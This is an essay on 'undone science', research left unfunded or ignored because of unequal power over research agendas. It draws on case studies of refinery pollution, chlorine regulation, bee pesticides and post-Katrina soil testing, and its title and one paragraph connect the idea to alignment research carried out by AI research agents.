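# Undone science: research that systematically goes unperformed, and what the idea implies for alignment research done by AI

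## Where the idea of undone science came from

Undone science is a term from the sociology of science for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored, although some group outside the scientific establishment thinks it is worth doing. A standard example is research on the health of people who live beside oil refineries. Residents in Louisiana and California believed the air was making them ill, but neither they nor the state regulators had a study of people who breathe low doses of refinery chemicals every day.

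Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues gave the idea its usual definition in *Undone Science* (2010). Undone science is research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" that social movements and civil society organisations (charities, campaign groups, residents' associations) often argue deserves more attention. They add that these organisations see a "potentially broad social benefit" in the missing work. Under this definition, somebody has to say that the question deserves an answer. This is usually a challenger, meaning a group or a dissenting scientist outside the dominant institutions.

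Research on a question can be "incomplete" even when a good deal of science exists around it. Gwen Ottinger and Rachel Zurer's *Drowning in Data* (2011) describes how Ottinger, as a graduate student in 2001, tried to list safe levels for the chemicals that residents were finding in their air samples. She found plenty of official numbers, but they did not agree. One agency set its limits on eight-hour averages, another on annual ones, and the permitted levels for a single chemical such as benzene ranged from decimals to double digits. An official in Louisiana told her that his agency started from studies of workers and scaled the results to people exposed around the clock. A Texas regulator relied mostly on experiments with laboratory animals, plus a safety factor.

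Something similar happened in Avalon, Pennsylvania, across a channel of the Ohio River from a plant that baked coal into coke for steelmaking. According to Undark's *Undone Science* (2020), people there had complained about the pollution since the early 1950s. Officials eventually monitored some of the pollutants, and a study between 2005 and 2008 found a higher cancer risk than elsewhere in the county, but nobody tracked the residents' illnesses over time. One mother came to suspect that the plant had caused her sons' autism. Undark calls her certainty unfounded but adds that she might be right. Nobody can say much more without the research, and its absence isn't evidence that the people who want it are right about what it would find.

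### Before the term

Well before anyone spoke of undone science, sociologists were writing about scientific ignorance, which they at first treated mainly as something useful. In *Three Fragments From a Sociologist's Notebooks*, Robert Merton (1987), a central figure in the sociology of science, defined "specified ignorance" as the open acknowledgement of something that scientists do not yet know but need to know to gain further knowledge. He saw finding a problem as a step toward solving it. The list of open problems at the end of a scientific article is an everyday example of specified ignorance. Merton had used the phrase in passing in the 1950s, according to Peter Wehling's (2021) history of the subject, *Why Science Does Not Know*.

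Merton also saw, as Wehling points out, that scientists specify their ignorance selectively, but he did not pursue the point. His example was the study of deviant behaviour, where four schools of sociologists each picked out different gaps as worth filling. Gaps that no school picks out stay unspecified, perhaps because the usual methods cannot address them or because studying them promises little money or prestige. Frickel and colleagues cite a related observation made by Harriet Zuckerman in 1978, that scientists' theoretical commitments can lead them to recognise a gap and still judge it not worth studying. In these accounts, scientists judge what is worth studying, without any part yet for the refinery's neighbours.

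The historian Robert Proctor made the idea political in his 1995 book *Cancer Wars*. The book criticized the "war on cancer" that President Nixon had declared in 1971, in part because, Proctor argued, researchers had neglected the environmental causes of the disease. According to Wehling, Proctor wanted to know why we don't know what we don't know, and who gains and who loses by it. The causes he listed included outright censorship, which he conceded was rare, as well as failures to fund research, the absence or neglect of interested parties, and deliberate attempts to drown findings in noise. He proposed a "history of scientific nonevents", in which historians would explain the absence of a discovery as carefully as others explain discoveries. Proctor later named the study of how ignorance comes about "agnotology", and that field has mostly focused on companies that manufacture doubt. Wehling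 thinks the sociology of undone science has stayed closer than agnotology to Proctor's 1995 plan.

Frickel and colleagues count Marx's critique of political economy among the idea's older precedents, because Marx both attacked the assumptions of mainstream economics and tried to build the alternative it lacked. They say the same of feminist scholars who showed how little attention scientists had paid to gender and then proposed their own research programmes.

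### The term and its revisions

Woodhouse, Hess and two colleagues introduced the term in *Science Studies and Activism* (2002), an essay addressed to their own discipline, science and technology studies. In *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, an overview of his own work, Hess lists the essay as the first discussion of the concept. The four authors wanted researchers in the field who studied how scientists settle controversies to look as well at "roads not considered, projects not begun". They described undone science as socially relevant research topics that get too little study, "often because there is no group with both money and interest in them". The refinery case fits this description closely, because the neighbours who wanted the answer had no money and the company had little reason to spend its own on finding out.

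Green chemistry is the most persuasive of their three examples, because they could point to substitutes that already worked. Water or ethyl lactate could replace the hazardous solvent toluene, and a new way of making ibuprofen avoided producing formaldehyde and cyanide. If such alternatives were feasible and chemists had seldom looked for them, something other than what was chemically possible had shaped the field. The second example was alternative medicine, where they complained that nobody had adequate data on whether diets high in organic vegetables and whole grains help to control tumours. The third was research for a country that meant to defend itself by strikes, boycotts and non-cooperation, which would need, for instance, communication networks that an invader could not easily shut down. They acknowledged that this last idea might seem quaint, and suggested that the reaction could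 be a sign of how far military thinking had crowded out the alternatives. That may be so, but by the same reasoning any lack of interest in an idea could count as evidence that it had been crowded out.

Woodhouse and colleagues conceded that nobody has a formula for the correct balance of research, so an allegation of "imbalance" can never be conclusive. They still accused their own field of it, citing Wesley Shrum's count that three of 366 articles published over ten years in two leading journals of science and technology studies dealt with agriculture in less-developed countries.

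David Hess, one of the four, made the idea central to his 2007 book *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*, which won the American Sociological Association's Robert K. Merton award. Brian Martin, another of the four, reviewed the book, and P2P Foundation's *Undone Science* reproduces part of his review. Martin uses the example of energy, where nuclear power and car design attract heavy research funding and energy efficiency gets much less, so environmentalists cannot support their proposals with equally authoritative research. A movement that opposes an industry is then at a political disadvantage because the studies it needs do not exist. Some movements respond by opposing the harmful technology, while others, such as renewable energy campaigners, try to develop the alternative and fill the research gap themselves.

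In 2002 the scholars had identified the gaps in research themselves. In their 2010 paper, Frickel, Hess and four co-authors defined undone science by the gaps that movements and civil society organisations identify, and they examined what such groups asked for. They pooled four separately designed projects, on chlorine chemistry, air monitoring near refineries, breast cancer charities and topics that scientists avoid. The projects were based mainly on interviews and time spent inside the organisations. Frickel and colleagues called the result preliminary. Three of the four cases concern health and the environment, and the team said they could not settle whether the findings apply to other fields of science.

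Hess refined the concept in two later works. *Undone Science and Social Movements* (2015) classes undone science as a known unknown, meaning a gap that people can identify, as opposed to a question nobody has thought to ask. Hess's 2016 book, *Undone Science*, sums up the theory by describing undone science as "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality", inequality that shows up in what funders treat as important and unimportant. In *Science as Social Struggle*, a review from the left, Syed Raza quotes this passage and finds the book too mild, arguing that Hess treats capitalism as a background condition, offers no theory of it, and never seriously asks what science would look like in a different kind of society. That is a fair description of the book, but whether it is a fault depends on what one wants from the concept. A reader can accept that unequal power leaves particular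 questions unstudied without first settling what should replace the market.

### Why research would follow money

A research agenda is the set of questions that a field, funder or organisation chooses to work on. Some choice is unavoidable. Brian Martin notes in *Strategies for Alternative Science* that scientists do only a portion of the research they could do. Much of the choice depends on funding. A ministry or company announces what it will pay for, and scientists who need salaries and equipment write proposals to match. They then train students in those problems and methods, so a few years later almost everyone qualified to apply for funding is qualified only for the same kind of research.

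Historians have documented this across whole fields. Woodhouse and colleagues name microelectronics, oceanography, aeronautics and psychology as fields that military funding steered, and Frickel and colleagues cite histories of disciplines in which some subfields declined while government and industry supported others. The sociologist June Jeon, whose ethnography Wehling describes, found the same pattern in individual careers. Scientists whose funding ran out often dropped the topic readily, and justified doing so with the idea that a mature scientist stays open to new issues.

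Frickel and colleagues argue that political and industrial elites set the priorities of both public and private funders, and that research has become so complex, dependent on technology and expensive that scientists can seldom manage without those funders. Knowledge therefore tends to rest on "the cultural assumptions and material interests of privileged groups". A company that declines to pay for a health study of its neighbours may be protecting an interest. Officials who take studies of adult workers as the natural starting point for a safety limit may only be sharing an assumption about where good data come from, without anyone wanting to prevent other studies. Woodhouse and colleagues add that most experts outside universities work for companies or for government officials who tend to side with business, so fewer experts work on the problems of people with less power.

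"Undone Science" (2010) calls this "only a tendency" and lists what works against it. There are many funders, and one may pay for what another refuses. Elites disagree among themselves. Movement organisations also differ, so a question that one ignores may matter to another. Science also keeps a limited autonomy, a point the paper takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. And some projects are cheap enough to do without a grant. The refinery neighbours took their air samples with a device that Ottinger and Zurer describe as little more than a five-gallon plastic paint bucket with a sealed lid and a special bag inside. Woodhouse and colleagues note that much work in the social sciences and humanities costs so little that scholars can pay for it themselves.

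Challengers sometimes get the study they want. In two towns in the south of France, Barbara Allen of Virginia Tech led a survey with local residents, who had complained for years of illness from the surrounding industry. Undark reports that the survey found higher rates of adult-onset asthma, type 1 diabetes and cancer than in other parts of the country, and that residents then used the results to fight a new permit for a waste incinerator. Hess sees such cases as part of a wider trend in which scientists and regulators answer more often to patients, users and movements. He contrasts this trend with industry's growing influence on universities, which he says it does not necessarily offset. Frickel and colleagues warn that even when the research is done, the knowledge can carry a stigma and the scientists who produced it may lose standing.

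These exceptions make the causal claim more plausible but also harder to test. One study that embarrasses an industry does not refute a claim about a tendency, and four cases are not enough to measure how strong the tendency is. Measuring it would take systematic comparison across universities, governments, companies and communities, which Frickel and colleagues recommended but did not attempt.

Alignment research, a younger field with its own agenda, aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. The companies that build the most advanced models also fund and direct this research. A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports the results with little human help. In AI-run alignment research, these agents do most of the work, including choosing some of the questions.

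## What makes an absence of research count as undone science

Someone could call almost any unanswered question neglected, so the concept is useful only if it leaves most of them out. The definition that Frickel and colleagues gave in 2010, together with what Hess later added about inequality, comes to five conditions:

1. The research is missing.
2. Somebody can state the question.
3. Somebody outside the dominant institutions holds that it is worth answering.
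4. The absence has a structural cause, meaning that it comes from unequal power over research priorities and not from chance.
5. An answer would benefit people beyond the dominant group.

The refinery neighbours meet all five without much strain. Most other cases meet some of them easily and need an argument for the rest.

### Testing the conditions

Research can be missing even where data are plentiful. Residents of Norco, Louisiana, used the bucket samplers to record very high concentrations of toxic compounds in their neighbourhood, which prompted Shell Chemical to begin an extensive monitoring programme there in 2002. The programme measured long-term averages, so it could not help with the short bursts of pollution that occur when a plant flares gas or has an accident, as Frickel and colleagues point out. Whether research is missing depends on the exact question, and a company and its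 neighbours can disagree in good faith about whether it is. Hess (2022), in *Undone Science and Smart Cities*, loosens the condition further by counting a "low volume of research" as well as none at all. That seems right, since one small study rarely settles a question, but it means nobody can check this condition just by looking for a paper on the subject.

Being able to state a question is demanding. In *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, Wilholt (2020) sets out the conditions for being consciously ignorant of something. The person must understand the question, lack the right answer and believe that they lack it. The question must also have a right answer, and the person must think that it has one. Columbus understood the question of how far Japan lay from the Canary Islands, but he was not consciously ignorant of the answer because he thought he knew it. The real distance was almost five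 times his figure. Someone who wonders why yellow bile causes warm diseases isn't consciously ignorant either, because that question has no right answer.

Both kinds of failure turn up in disputes over undone science. An official who believes that existing limits protect people living near refineries is in Columbus's position and sees no missing study. A challenger can ask a question that rests on a mistaken assumption. If a mother asks which of a coke plant's chemicals caused her sons' autism, there is no right answer unless one of the chemicals did cause it. A better question for a research agenda is whether living near the plant raises the risk of autism, because it has an answer either way.

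The 2010 paper is inconsistent about whether somebody must want the answer for missing research to count as undone science. In the abstract, Frickel and colleagues write that movements and civil society organisations "often identify" the missing research. On the following page they define undone science as research "identified by social movements and other civil society organizations" as potentially beneficial, which excludes the cases, allowed by "often", that no such group has identified. Hess's later wordings differ in the same way. On his web page, he equates undone science with the systematic underfunding of potentially beneficial research, which scientists and citizens then identify, so the gap exists before anyone notices it. In his 2022 chapter, undone science "emerges when actors mobilize" and find little research to support their concerns, so it does not exist until they mobilise.

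The structural condition does the most to keep the concept from covering every gap in research, because many gaps arise without anyone protecting an interest. After Edmond Becquerel discovered in 1839 that light can produce an electric current, physicists were very interested for about two years, then lost interest even though nobody could explain the effect. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, got only scattered attention from the 1780s until the early twentieth century. Wilholt, who gives both examples, suggests that scientists pass over such questions when their existing methods offer no reasonable chance of success.

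Wilholt also suggests why scientists might avoid the refinery question without any pressure from funders. Following the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, he calls ignorance deep when people know that they cannot think of a single plausible answer, and he argues that deep questions attract scientists because answering one raises many more. In Bromberger's example, prison guards who find an escape tunnel are deeply ignorant if they have no idea where the prisoner put the earth, but not if they know he must have used either the moat or the garden. The refinery question isn't deep in this sense, since everyone can see that the air either harms the neighbours or doesn't. A preference for deep questions could therefore explain some of the neglect, but probably not much, because companies and governments fund research on a great many questions that aren't deep, such as whether a drug works better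 than a placebo.

Groups other than industry and the state can also have the power to keep research from being done. Joanna Kempner, one of Frickel's co-authors, interviewed researchers who avoided trials of moderate drinking for alcoholics because they expected opposition from lay groups. Frickel and colleagues count this as undone science too, although outsiders caused the gap. Hess's phrase "relations of inequality" fits such cases awkwardly, unless it refers to power over the particular question rather than power in general.

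The 2010 definition requires only that the benefit be "potentially broad". That qualification is necessary because, as Wilholt observes, practical value belongs to answers, and researchers have to choose questions before they have the answers. Nobody can say how useful it would be to know why sunlight makes some people sneeze until somebody finds out why. A refinery study is easier to judge in advance because the residents could use either result, whether to press for cleaner air or to stop worrying about it.

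The publisher's abstract for Hess's 2016 book has a looser test, research "potentially valuable to the goals of industrial transition movements", which try to change how an industry works. But knowledge can help a movement win without helping anyone else, so usefulness to a movement isn't enough. Requiring a "broad" benefit, on the other hand, can exclude too much. The policies that challengers oppose, as Frickel and colleagues describe them, include ones that fail "historically disempowered groups" as well as ones that fail society at large. A benefit to a small group should therefore count, provided that group isn't already setting the agenda.

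### Whether a question nobody has named can be undone science

Hess classed undone science as a known unknown in *Undone science and social movements*. But Jeff Howard, who contributed the chlorine chemistry study to the 2010 paper, proposes there that important forms of undone science can remain "implicit and unarticulated" until mainstream science faces a challenger. It is hard to see how anyone could know that an answer is missing if nobody has articulated the question.

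Part of the conflict disappears once we specify whose knowledge we mean. Gaudet (2014), in *Absence and Presence in Science*, calls non-knowledge "active" when scientists take it into account in their planning and theorising, and "latent" when they don't. A question can be latent among scientists while people outside science discuss it every day. In Gaudet's example, taken from María Puig de la Bellacasa's work on soil, scientists who support intensive farming have no place in their research for soil as a living community that includes people, though others have long understood it that way. The refinery neighbours' question was latent in the same sense. In such cases Hess and Howard can both be right, because the challengers know of the gap and mainstream scientists have not yet put it into words.

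Questions that nobody has asked, inside science or outside it, are a harder case, but there are good reasons to exclude them. What people don't know is infinite, as Wilholt stresses, and they can direct research only at the part they are aware of. If unasked questions counted, every society would have an endless supply of undone science, and no one could check whether answering a given question would help anybody. A challenger also leaves evidence that somebody wanted the answer, such as petitions, air samples and people willing to give interviews.

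But a definition that requires a challenger has odd consequences. Undone science about a refinery would come into existence on the day residents founded their group, even though the research itself had not changed. A government could also reduce the amount of undone science in the country by banning residents' groups. Such a definition confuses the absence of research with people's awareness of that absence. Wilholt makes a parallel point about ignorance in general. Climate researchers made people aware that they did not know how clouds affect the climate, but Stone Age people were already ignorant of it.

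Howard's position avoids that result. Drawing on his case, Frickel and colleagues write that undone science may be a "latent scientific potential" held down by the "mobilization of bias", a phrase from political theory for how an institution's ordinary rules and assumptions keep some issues from coming up. If power over research works well enough, nobody objects to the neglect of the most neglected questions. But an analyst can then pick any question and cite the lack of objections as proof of suppression.

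Wilholt distinguishes ignorance that people overlook only through inattention from ignorance he calls "thoroughly opaque", where they lack the concepts or background beliefs to ask the question. He imagines an Aristotelian physicist who has read that the mayfly walks on four legs and has no interest in insects. That physicist could discover the mistake in an afternoon, but could not have asked what force keeps the planets in their orbits, because in Aristotelian physics heavenly bodies circle by nature and need no force.

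Unnamed questions of the mayfly type are reasonable candidates for *potential* undone science, because people could state them with concepts they already have and would have a reason to if they had the time, money or information. Thoroughly opaque questions are not candidates, however useful their answers would have been. An analyst who states a potential question becomes its first challenger, as Woodhouse and colleagues did in 2002. The analyst then rightly bears a heavier burden of proof, having to show the structural cause and the benefit without any movement's testimony. The label also needs a date. *The unknown in process* (Gross, 2007) argues that the types of unknown are connected and change over time, so a question can be potential undone science in one decade and a campaign demand in the next.

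### Neighbouring kinds of ignorance

Most unanswered questions are ordinary ones that nobody has got round to. Wilholt does not know how many pebbles cover the roof of the main building at Bielefeld University, and he doesn't expect that anyone ever will or that it will ever bother anyone. Ordinary gaps can matter more than that. In *Undone Science and Smart Cities*, Hess found that campaigners against wireless electricity meters in the United States publicised risks, did their own research and identified non-controversial topics for future study. He lists those topics separately from the "deeper problems of undone science" that the campaigners also pointed to. A topic that everyone is content to see researched is an ordinary gap, at least until it fails to get funding.

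Secrecy differs from undone science because somebody has the knowledge. In the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), Proctor mentions a semi-secret plant in southern Ohio, built to produce uranium-235, that few people have heard of. The people who ran it knew what it was for. Croissant (2014), in an article also called *Agnotology*, notes more generally that ignorance is not always due to absent knowledge.

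Proctor's field, agnotology, covers both secrecy and neglect. He divides ignorance into a native state that people grow out of, a selective choice, in which looking at one thing means ignoring another, and a strategic ploy. Undone science falls mostly under selective choice. But when he explained the field in Discover's *Why Did Western Drs. Promote Tobacco While the Nazis Fought Cancer?*, his examples were military secrecy and the tobacco industry's effort to manufacture doubt. A 1969 internal memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product." According to Physics Today, scientists had by then proven the links between smoking and disease. The research had been done, and the company was trying to stop the public from accepting it.

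A tobacco company and a residents' group can both complain that the science is not settled. Wilholt suggests telling them apart by their aims. Someone who exposes ignorance honestly wants the inquiry to continue until there is an answer, while an "ignorance-monger" treats the ignorance as the goal. He admits that the difference is often hard to see, because the two sides usually dispute whether the belief under attack was ever knowledge. In practice, one could ask whether a group would support a study that might go against it. Refinery neighbours who back a health survey that could clear the refinery, for example, are not trying to prolong doubt.

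Frickel and colleagues take three further terms from the sociologist Matthias Gross. Nonknowledge is a known unknown that people consider worth pursuing. Negative knowledge is knowledge that they judge dangerous or not worth pursuing. Nescience is a lack of any knowledge about the unknown, which makes a real surprise possible. A movement sees undone science as nonknowledge, while elites and some researchers may see it as negative knowledge. For example, a marginal group of campaigners wants more research on the environmental causes of breast cancer, while the majority of campaigners and the dominant research networks may think it not worth doing. But negative knowledge may have no challenger. The Nuremberg Code set strict limits on human experimentation so that nobody would repeat what Nazi doctors did, and no movement is asking for those experiments.

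The standard case of nescience is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Chemists first made them at the end of the 1920s, and industry valued them for their stability. Wehling notes that some risk assessment took place before mass production began in the 1930s. Nobody considered that the compounds might rise into the stratosphere, split, and release chlorine that would set off a chain reaction. An answer would have benefited practically everyone alive, but there was no challenger and no neglected proposal because nobody had thought of the question. Calling the missing research undone science would suggest that someone in the 1930s had turned it down.

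Undoable science is research that people call for but that nobody can carry out with the money and techniques available. Howard's example is testing many thousands of chlorinated chemicals one by one. Frickel and colleagues count undoable science as a category of undone science, so the two concepts overlap, whereas the other kinds of ignorance are mostly alternatives to undone science. According to Wehling, Hess also accepts that research a movement identifies may not be doable in time to affect a political decision. Undoable science needs a separate name because a bigger budget, the usual remedy, won't produce the answer.

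Undone science is hardest to distinguish from what Wehling and other sociologists at the University of Augsburg have, since about 2005, called cultures of non-knowledge. They built on Ludwik Fleck, a Polish bacteriologist who argued in 1935 that training teaches scientists to see certain forms and makes them unable to see what contradicts those forms. On this view, excellent research produces blind spots just as poor research does, and scientists are mostly unaware of them. For example, regulators who want a broad picture of air quality take samples over twenty-four hours, every sixth day. This method suits long averages, and for the same reason it hides a burst of pollution that lasts a few minutes. That could happen even with disinterested officials and well-funded laboratories.

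The Augsburg group is mainly interested in unknown unknowns and sociologists of undone science in known ones, but the air samples are an example of both. The blind spot is challenged once residents with buckets ask about the bursts, and it may have a structural cause, since officials keep to averages because the rules refer to averages. As a remedy, Wehling wants scientists to examine how their own methods generate ignorance, and expects them to reduce that ignorance but never eliminate it, while Hess and Frickel would look at who decides what to fund.

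| Kind of ignorance | Example | Where it parts from undone science |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap | The number of pebbles on a university roof | Nobody is pressing for an answer, and no inequality explains the gap |
| Secret results | A semi-secret uranium plant | Somebody already has the knowledge |
| Manufactured doubt | Smoking and disease after 1969 | The research exists, and a company disputes it |
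| Negative knowledge | Experiments of the kind the Nuremberg Code forbids | People judge the knowledge wrong, dangerous or pointless to seek |
| Nescience | CFCs and the ozone layer in the 1930s | Nobody can yet state the question |
| Undoable science | Testing every chlorinated chemical separately | It overlaps, but more money and goodwill would not be enough |
| Culture of non-knowledge | Day-long air samples that hide short bursts | A sound method causes the gap, whoever holds power |

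### Three hard cases

Suppose a university laboratory finds a compound that slows a fatal disease in mice. Two hundred people in the world have the disease, and no company will pay for a trial because it could never recover the cost. The research is missing, and anyone can state the question. The patients could be the challenger, since Hess's typology of movements, as Raza summarises it, includes campaigns for investment in under-researched diseases. But they are scattered over several continents and may never meet, and if no doctor or relative speaks for them, the trial is only potential undone science.

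The structural cause is harder to establish than it looks. The disease fits Woodhouse and colleagues' account exactly, since no group has both the money and a reason to spend it. It fits Hess's later emphasis on inequality less well, because a funder who gave every patient equal weight might still spend the money on more common diseases. Comparing it with an equally rare and serious disease whose patients were richer or better connected would help to separate the two explanations. Unequal power would be a good explanation if that disease had got its trials, but if it hadn't, the high cost per patient would explain both gaps. Few people would benefit from the research, but they have no say over the agenda, so the benefit is enough to count. The untested treatment is therefore undone science if there is a challenger and a comparison that points to unequal power, while unprofitability alone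 makes it only a plausible candidate.

A confidential study is not undone science, because somebody did the research. Suppose the refinery company commissioned a survey of its neighbours' health, got a clear result and kept it secret. The neighbours can state the question, want the answer and would benefit from it, and unequal power explains why they don't have it. But what they lack is knowledge that is, in the words of Croissant, whom Gaudet quotes, "available in one realm of social action, but absent in another". The remedy is also different, because the neighbours need a court order or a leak to reveal the result more than they need a grant for new research.

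The neighbours, however, may not know that the study exists. In that case, they would campaign for a new survey just as they would if none had been done. An outside analyst could also easily miss it and report that the research is missing when it was done but not disclosed. Secrecy can also lead to undone science later, because other scientists cannot check the company's methods, repeat the survey in another town or follow up a surprising result if they have never seen the study. If nobody will fund independent work of that kind, it can meet all five conditions even though the original survey does not.

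Frickel and colleagues give a real example of the dangerous experiment. They write that in 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California called for a moratorium on certain kinds of research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The scientists could describe the experiments in detail but chose not to do them because they judged the work too risky for the time being. This makes it negative knowledge in Gross's sense. The label applies whether or not their judgement was sound, so we can use it without settling whether some ignorance is desirable.

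An experiment that scientists have openly agreed not to run could also be undone science, but only if its absence had a structural cause and an outside group, such as patients waiting for a treatment, thought the answers were worth having. An open agreement with published reasons is weak evidence of a structural cause, but it is some evidence, because Frickel and colleagues observe that decisions about forbidden research usually take place among elites, with few chances for the public or most scientists to speak. The benefit would also have to outweigh the risk, and an experiment that might cure some people and infect others doesn't obviously help anyone beyond the dominant group. Unless an outside group could answer the safety argument, the experiment would not count as undone science. Research into the experiment's dangers would have a much better claim if an outside group wanted it and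 could not get it funded, since scientists can often do some of that research safely.

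## How questions stay unasked without being banned

The scientists at Asilomar announced which experiments they would not run and explained why. Most undone science does not result from such a decision. Sociologists who have studied particular gaps have seldom found anyone forbidding the research. More often, the gap was a by-product of officials following a test protocol or scientists looking for their next grant. Frickel and colleagues described four cases in 2010. Other studies, on soil in New Orleans, dying honey bees and careers in university laboratories, have found some of the same causes and a few new ones.

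### One chemical at a time

In the early 1990s, people around the Great Lakes were arguing about chlorine. Chemical manufacturers had contaminated the region, and scientists had documented threats to wildlife and people from long-lasting chlorinated pollutants. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the United States and Canada on the waters they share, wanted industry to give up most major uses of chlorine. They argued that governments should presume all chlorinated compounds dangerous, based on toxicology and long experience with compounds such as the insecticide DDT. Howard interviewed 27 regulators, campaigners, industrial chemists and others about the dispute, for about an hour each, and read the reports, press coverage and congressional testimony.

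The two sides disagreed about what to test before they disagreed about any result. Regulators in both countries restricted a chemical only when a detailed risk calculation for that substance justified it, and the public had to prove harm. Greenpeace and the commission wanted regulators to judge chlorinated chemicals as a class and companies to bear the burden of proof. Under the existing rules, a scientist could show that one solvent was harmful, but nobody was responsible for asking whether chlorine chemistry in general was, and no study of a single substance could answer that.

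Brad Lienhart of the Chlorine Chemistry Council, an industry body, insisted that "you have to look at each product's physical and chemical characteristics". Compounds that share an element can indeed behave very differently, but there are tens of thousands of chlorinated products, by-products and breakdown products, perhaps hundreds of thousands. An agency that assessed a hundred a year would need five centuries to assess fifty thousand. The commission added that manufacturers cannot precisely predict or control the mix of compounds they produce, so even a complete list of products would omit some compounds. Frickel and colleagues conclude that a campaigner who demands more research on one chemical is tacitly supporting a system that will never assess them all.

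Howard sorts the research in this dispute into pairs. In each pair, one line of work goes ahead, or would if the challengers prevailed, and the other doesn't.

| Approach to regulation | Research that goes ahead, or would | Its undone partner |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, one substance at a time | Regulators look into individual chlorinated chemicals as suspicions arise | A systematic search for all the unsafe ones |
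| Risk, one substance at a time | Companies develop new chlorinated chemicals | Systematic development of alternatives without chlorine |
| Precaution, the whole class at once | Companies systematically develop alternatives | Case-by-case work by companies to show that a particular chlorinated chemical is essential and safe |

Research on alternatives to chlorine was feasible, as was the green chemistry that Woodhouse and colleagues had in mind. But for most of a century, companies had put their money and trained staff into chlorine. One of Howard's confidential sources at the commission, who did not support the phase-out, agreed that the world could live without chlorine but said "that ain't gonna happen, because that is not our history!" By then, anyone who wanted to work on alternatives lacked funding and colleagues. Industry supporters also treated the idea as eccentric, and one called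 it a veiled attempt to return to "a pre-industrial Eden".

The challengers' own programme would also have left a gap, though a smaller one. Companies would have had to make the case for each chlorinated chemical they wanted to keep. Howard expects that they could have afforded to, since only a limited number would be worth defending. However, the challengers had not said how safe a chemical would have to be, which is a serious omission in a scheme that requires companies to prove safety.

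Similar pairs exist outside the chlorine industry. *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* notes that where research on a technology's risks is missing, there is often a much larger body of industry-funded research supporting its safety and efficacy. Someone who only counted the papers on such a technology would conclude that scientists had studied it well.

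### Tests that miss the effect

The residents who sampled air near refineries had a different measurement problem. Ottinger, who had a background in engineering, volunteered between 2001 and 2003 with two groups that supported them, Communities for a Better Environment in California and the Louisiana Bucket Brigade. She spent ten hours a week helping each group choose monitoring methods and interpret the results. She also interviewed 13 people in California and more than 40 in Louisiana, including regulators and industry representatives.

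Official standards helped the residents at first. Agencies and companies collect air in steel canisters and analyse it by a method set out in federal rules. The residents collected air in buckets but used the same analysis, so anyone could compare the two kinds of sample directly. A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) laboratory had also checked the quality of bucket results early on, so the residents could describe the bucket as "EPA-approved" and answer critics who suggested that the chemicals came from the device and not from the air.

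Officials then used other parts of the same standards to dismiss what the residents found. Louisiana sets limits for individual chemicals as averages over eight hours or a year, but a bucket fills in minutes. In 2001 the Bucket Brigade took a sample near the Orion refinery in New Sarpy and announced that the benzene in the air that day was "29 times the legal limit". Jim Hazlett, who worked on air quality for the state, complained about headlines like this. "You can't really take that data and apply it to an ambient air standard," he told Ottinger.

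Hazlett's arithmetic is sound. If the air held 29 times the permitted level of benzene for ten minutes and none otherwise, the average over eight hours would be about 60 per cent of the limit, and the average over a year less than a thousandth of it. But the residents wanted to know whether short bursts make people ill. Regulators cannot settle that with a limit on the average, because whoever wrote the limit had already decided that averages were what mattered.

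The follow-up had the same bias. Regulators and companies sometimes responded to a bucket reading with more inspections or monitoring. They checked the result, traced the source and repaired what they assumed was an isolated fault. They didn't usually ask whether the plant was harming its neighbours even when it was working normally.

Beekeepers have had similar trouble with pesticide tests. In 2006 some in the United States began reporting hives that had lost most of their adult bees. Scientists named the condition colony collapse disorder, and many beekeepers suspected farm insecticides. Companies that test pesticides for regulators follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for planning, running and recording safety studies. *Ignorance and industry*, a chapter by Kleinman and Suryanarayanan on the pesticide maker Bayer, argues that following these rules may leave subtler effects unknown,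 such as harm that builds up slowly or comes from several chemicals acting together. A standard toxicity test looks for the dose that kills half of a batch of bees within about two days, so a bee that lives but can no longer find its way back to the hive counts as a survivor.

Kleinman and Suryanarayanan think the bee case is more complicated than the tobacco companies' campaign of doubt, because a company could leave people ignorant while fully following the rules. They also describe how Bayer co-opted beekeepers through joint research. This does not show that insecticides caused the collapses. Scientists still disagree about which factors matter most and how they interact. They have mostly studied bees and colonies under controlled conditions, which makes interactions in the field harder to see.

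According to *Ignorance loops*, the gap also perpetuates itself in California. State and county regulators will typically investigate a bee kill only when the cause is a pesticide labelled as toxic to bees, so nobody collects data on pesticides that lack this label and weaken bees without killing them. Beekeepers get frustrated and have less reason to report their losses. With fewer reports, regulators are even less likely to learn that one of these pesticides is harmful, and the absence of complaints can look like evidence that it is safe.

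### Soil in New Orleans

Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 per cent of the land in New Orleans in August 2005, and the water stirred up chemicals from homes, petrol stations, dry cleaners and up to 350,000 vehicles. People deciding whether to return needed to know whether their own block was safe. Over about a year, a testing programme led by the EPA produced more than 400,000 chemical and biological analyses across four parishes. If questions went unanswered only for lack of money or effort, this programme should have answered many of them.

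In *Mapping knowledge investments in the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Frickel, Campanella and Vincent (2009) matched the EPA's records for the city's 952 sampling points to census data on race and income. They measured how densely the agency had sampled each kind of neighbourhood, how long it had kept returning, and how many tests it had run on each sample.

Officials had described the testing as very thorough. EPA's *Sediment Re-Sampling* (2005), a December news release, stated that the laboratories had tested each sample for about 200 chemicals. They tested no sample for all 200, but the statement was roughly true of the first round, when they usually tested for about 195. Over the whole year, however, they tested about 27 per cent of the samples in the city for 193 to 195 substances, 44 per cent for 124 to 128, and 26 per cent for just one or two.

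The way the agency followed up its early results narrowed its tests. In February 2006 it returned to 32 "hot spots" where it had found high levels of lead, arsenic or benzo(a)pyrene, a cancer-causing product of burning. It took 256 soil samples there and tested each for only one or two of those substances. Returning to places where the first tests had found something was reasonable, but a test for lead will not detect a pesticide, and the places the first round missed still had no samples.

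The city's poor and Black neighbourhoods were sampled more heavily than the rest. The three researchers had not expected this, because earlier work on environmental inequality had suggested that such neighbourhoods would get less attention. On flooded blocks where at least 80 per cent of residents were Black, there was one sampling point for every 4.7 blocks, compared with one for every 14.1 where fewer than 20 per cent were.

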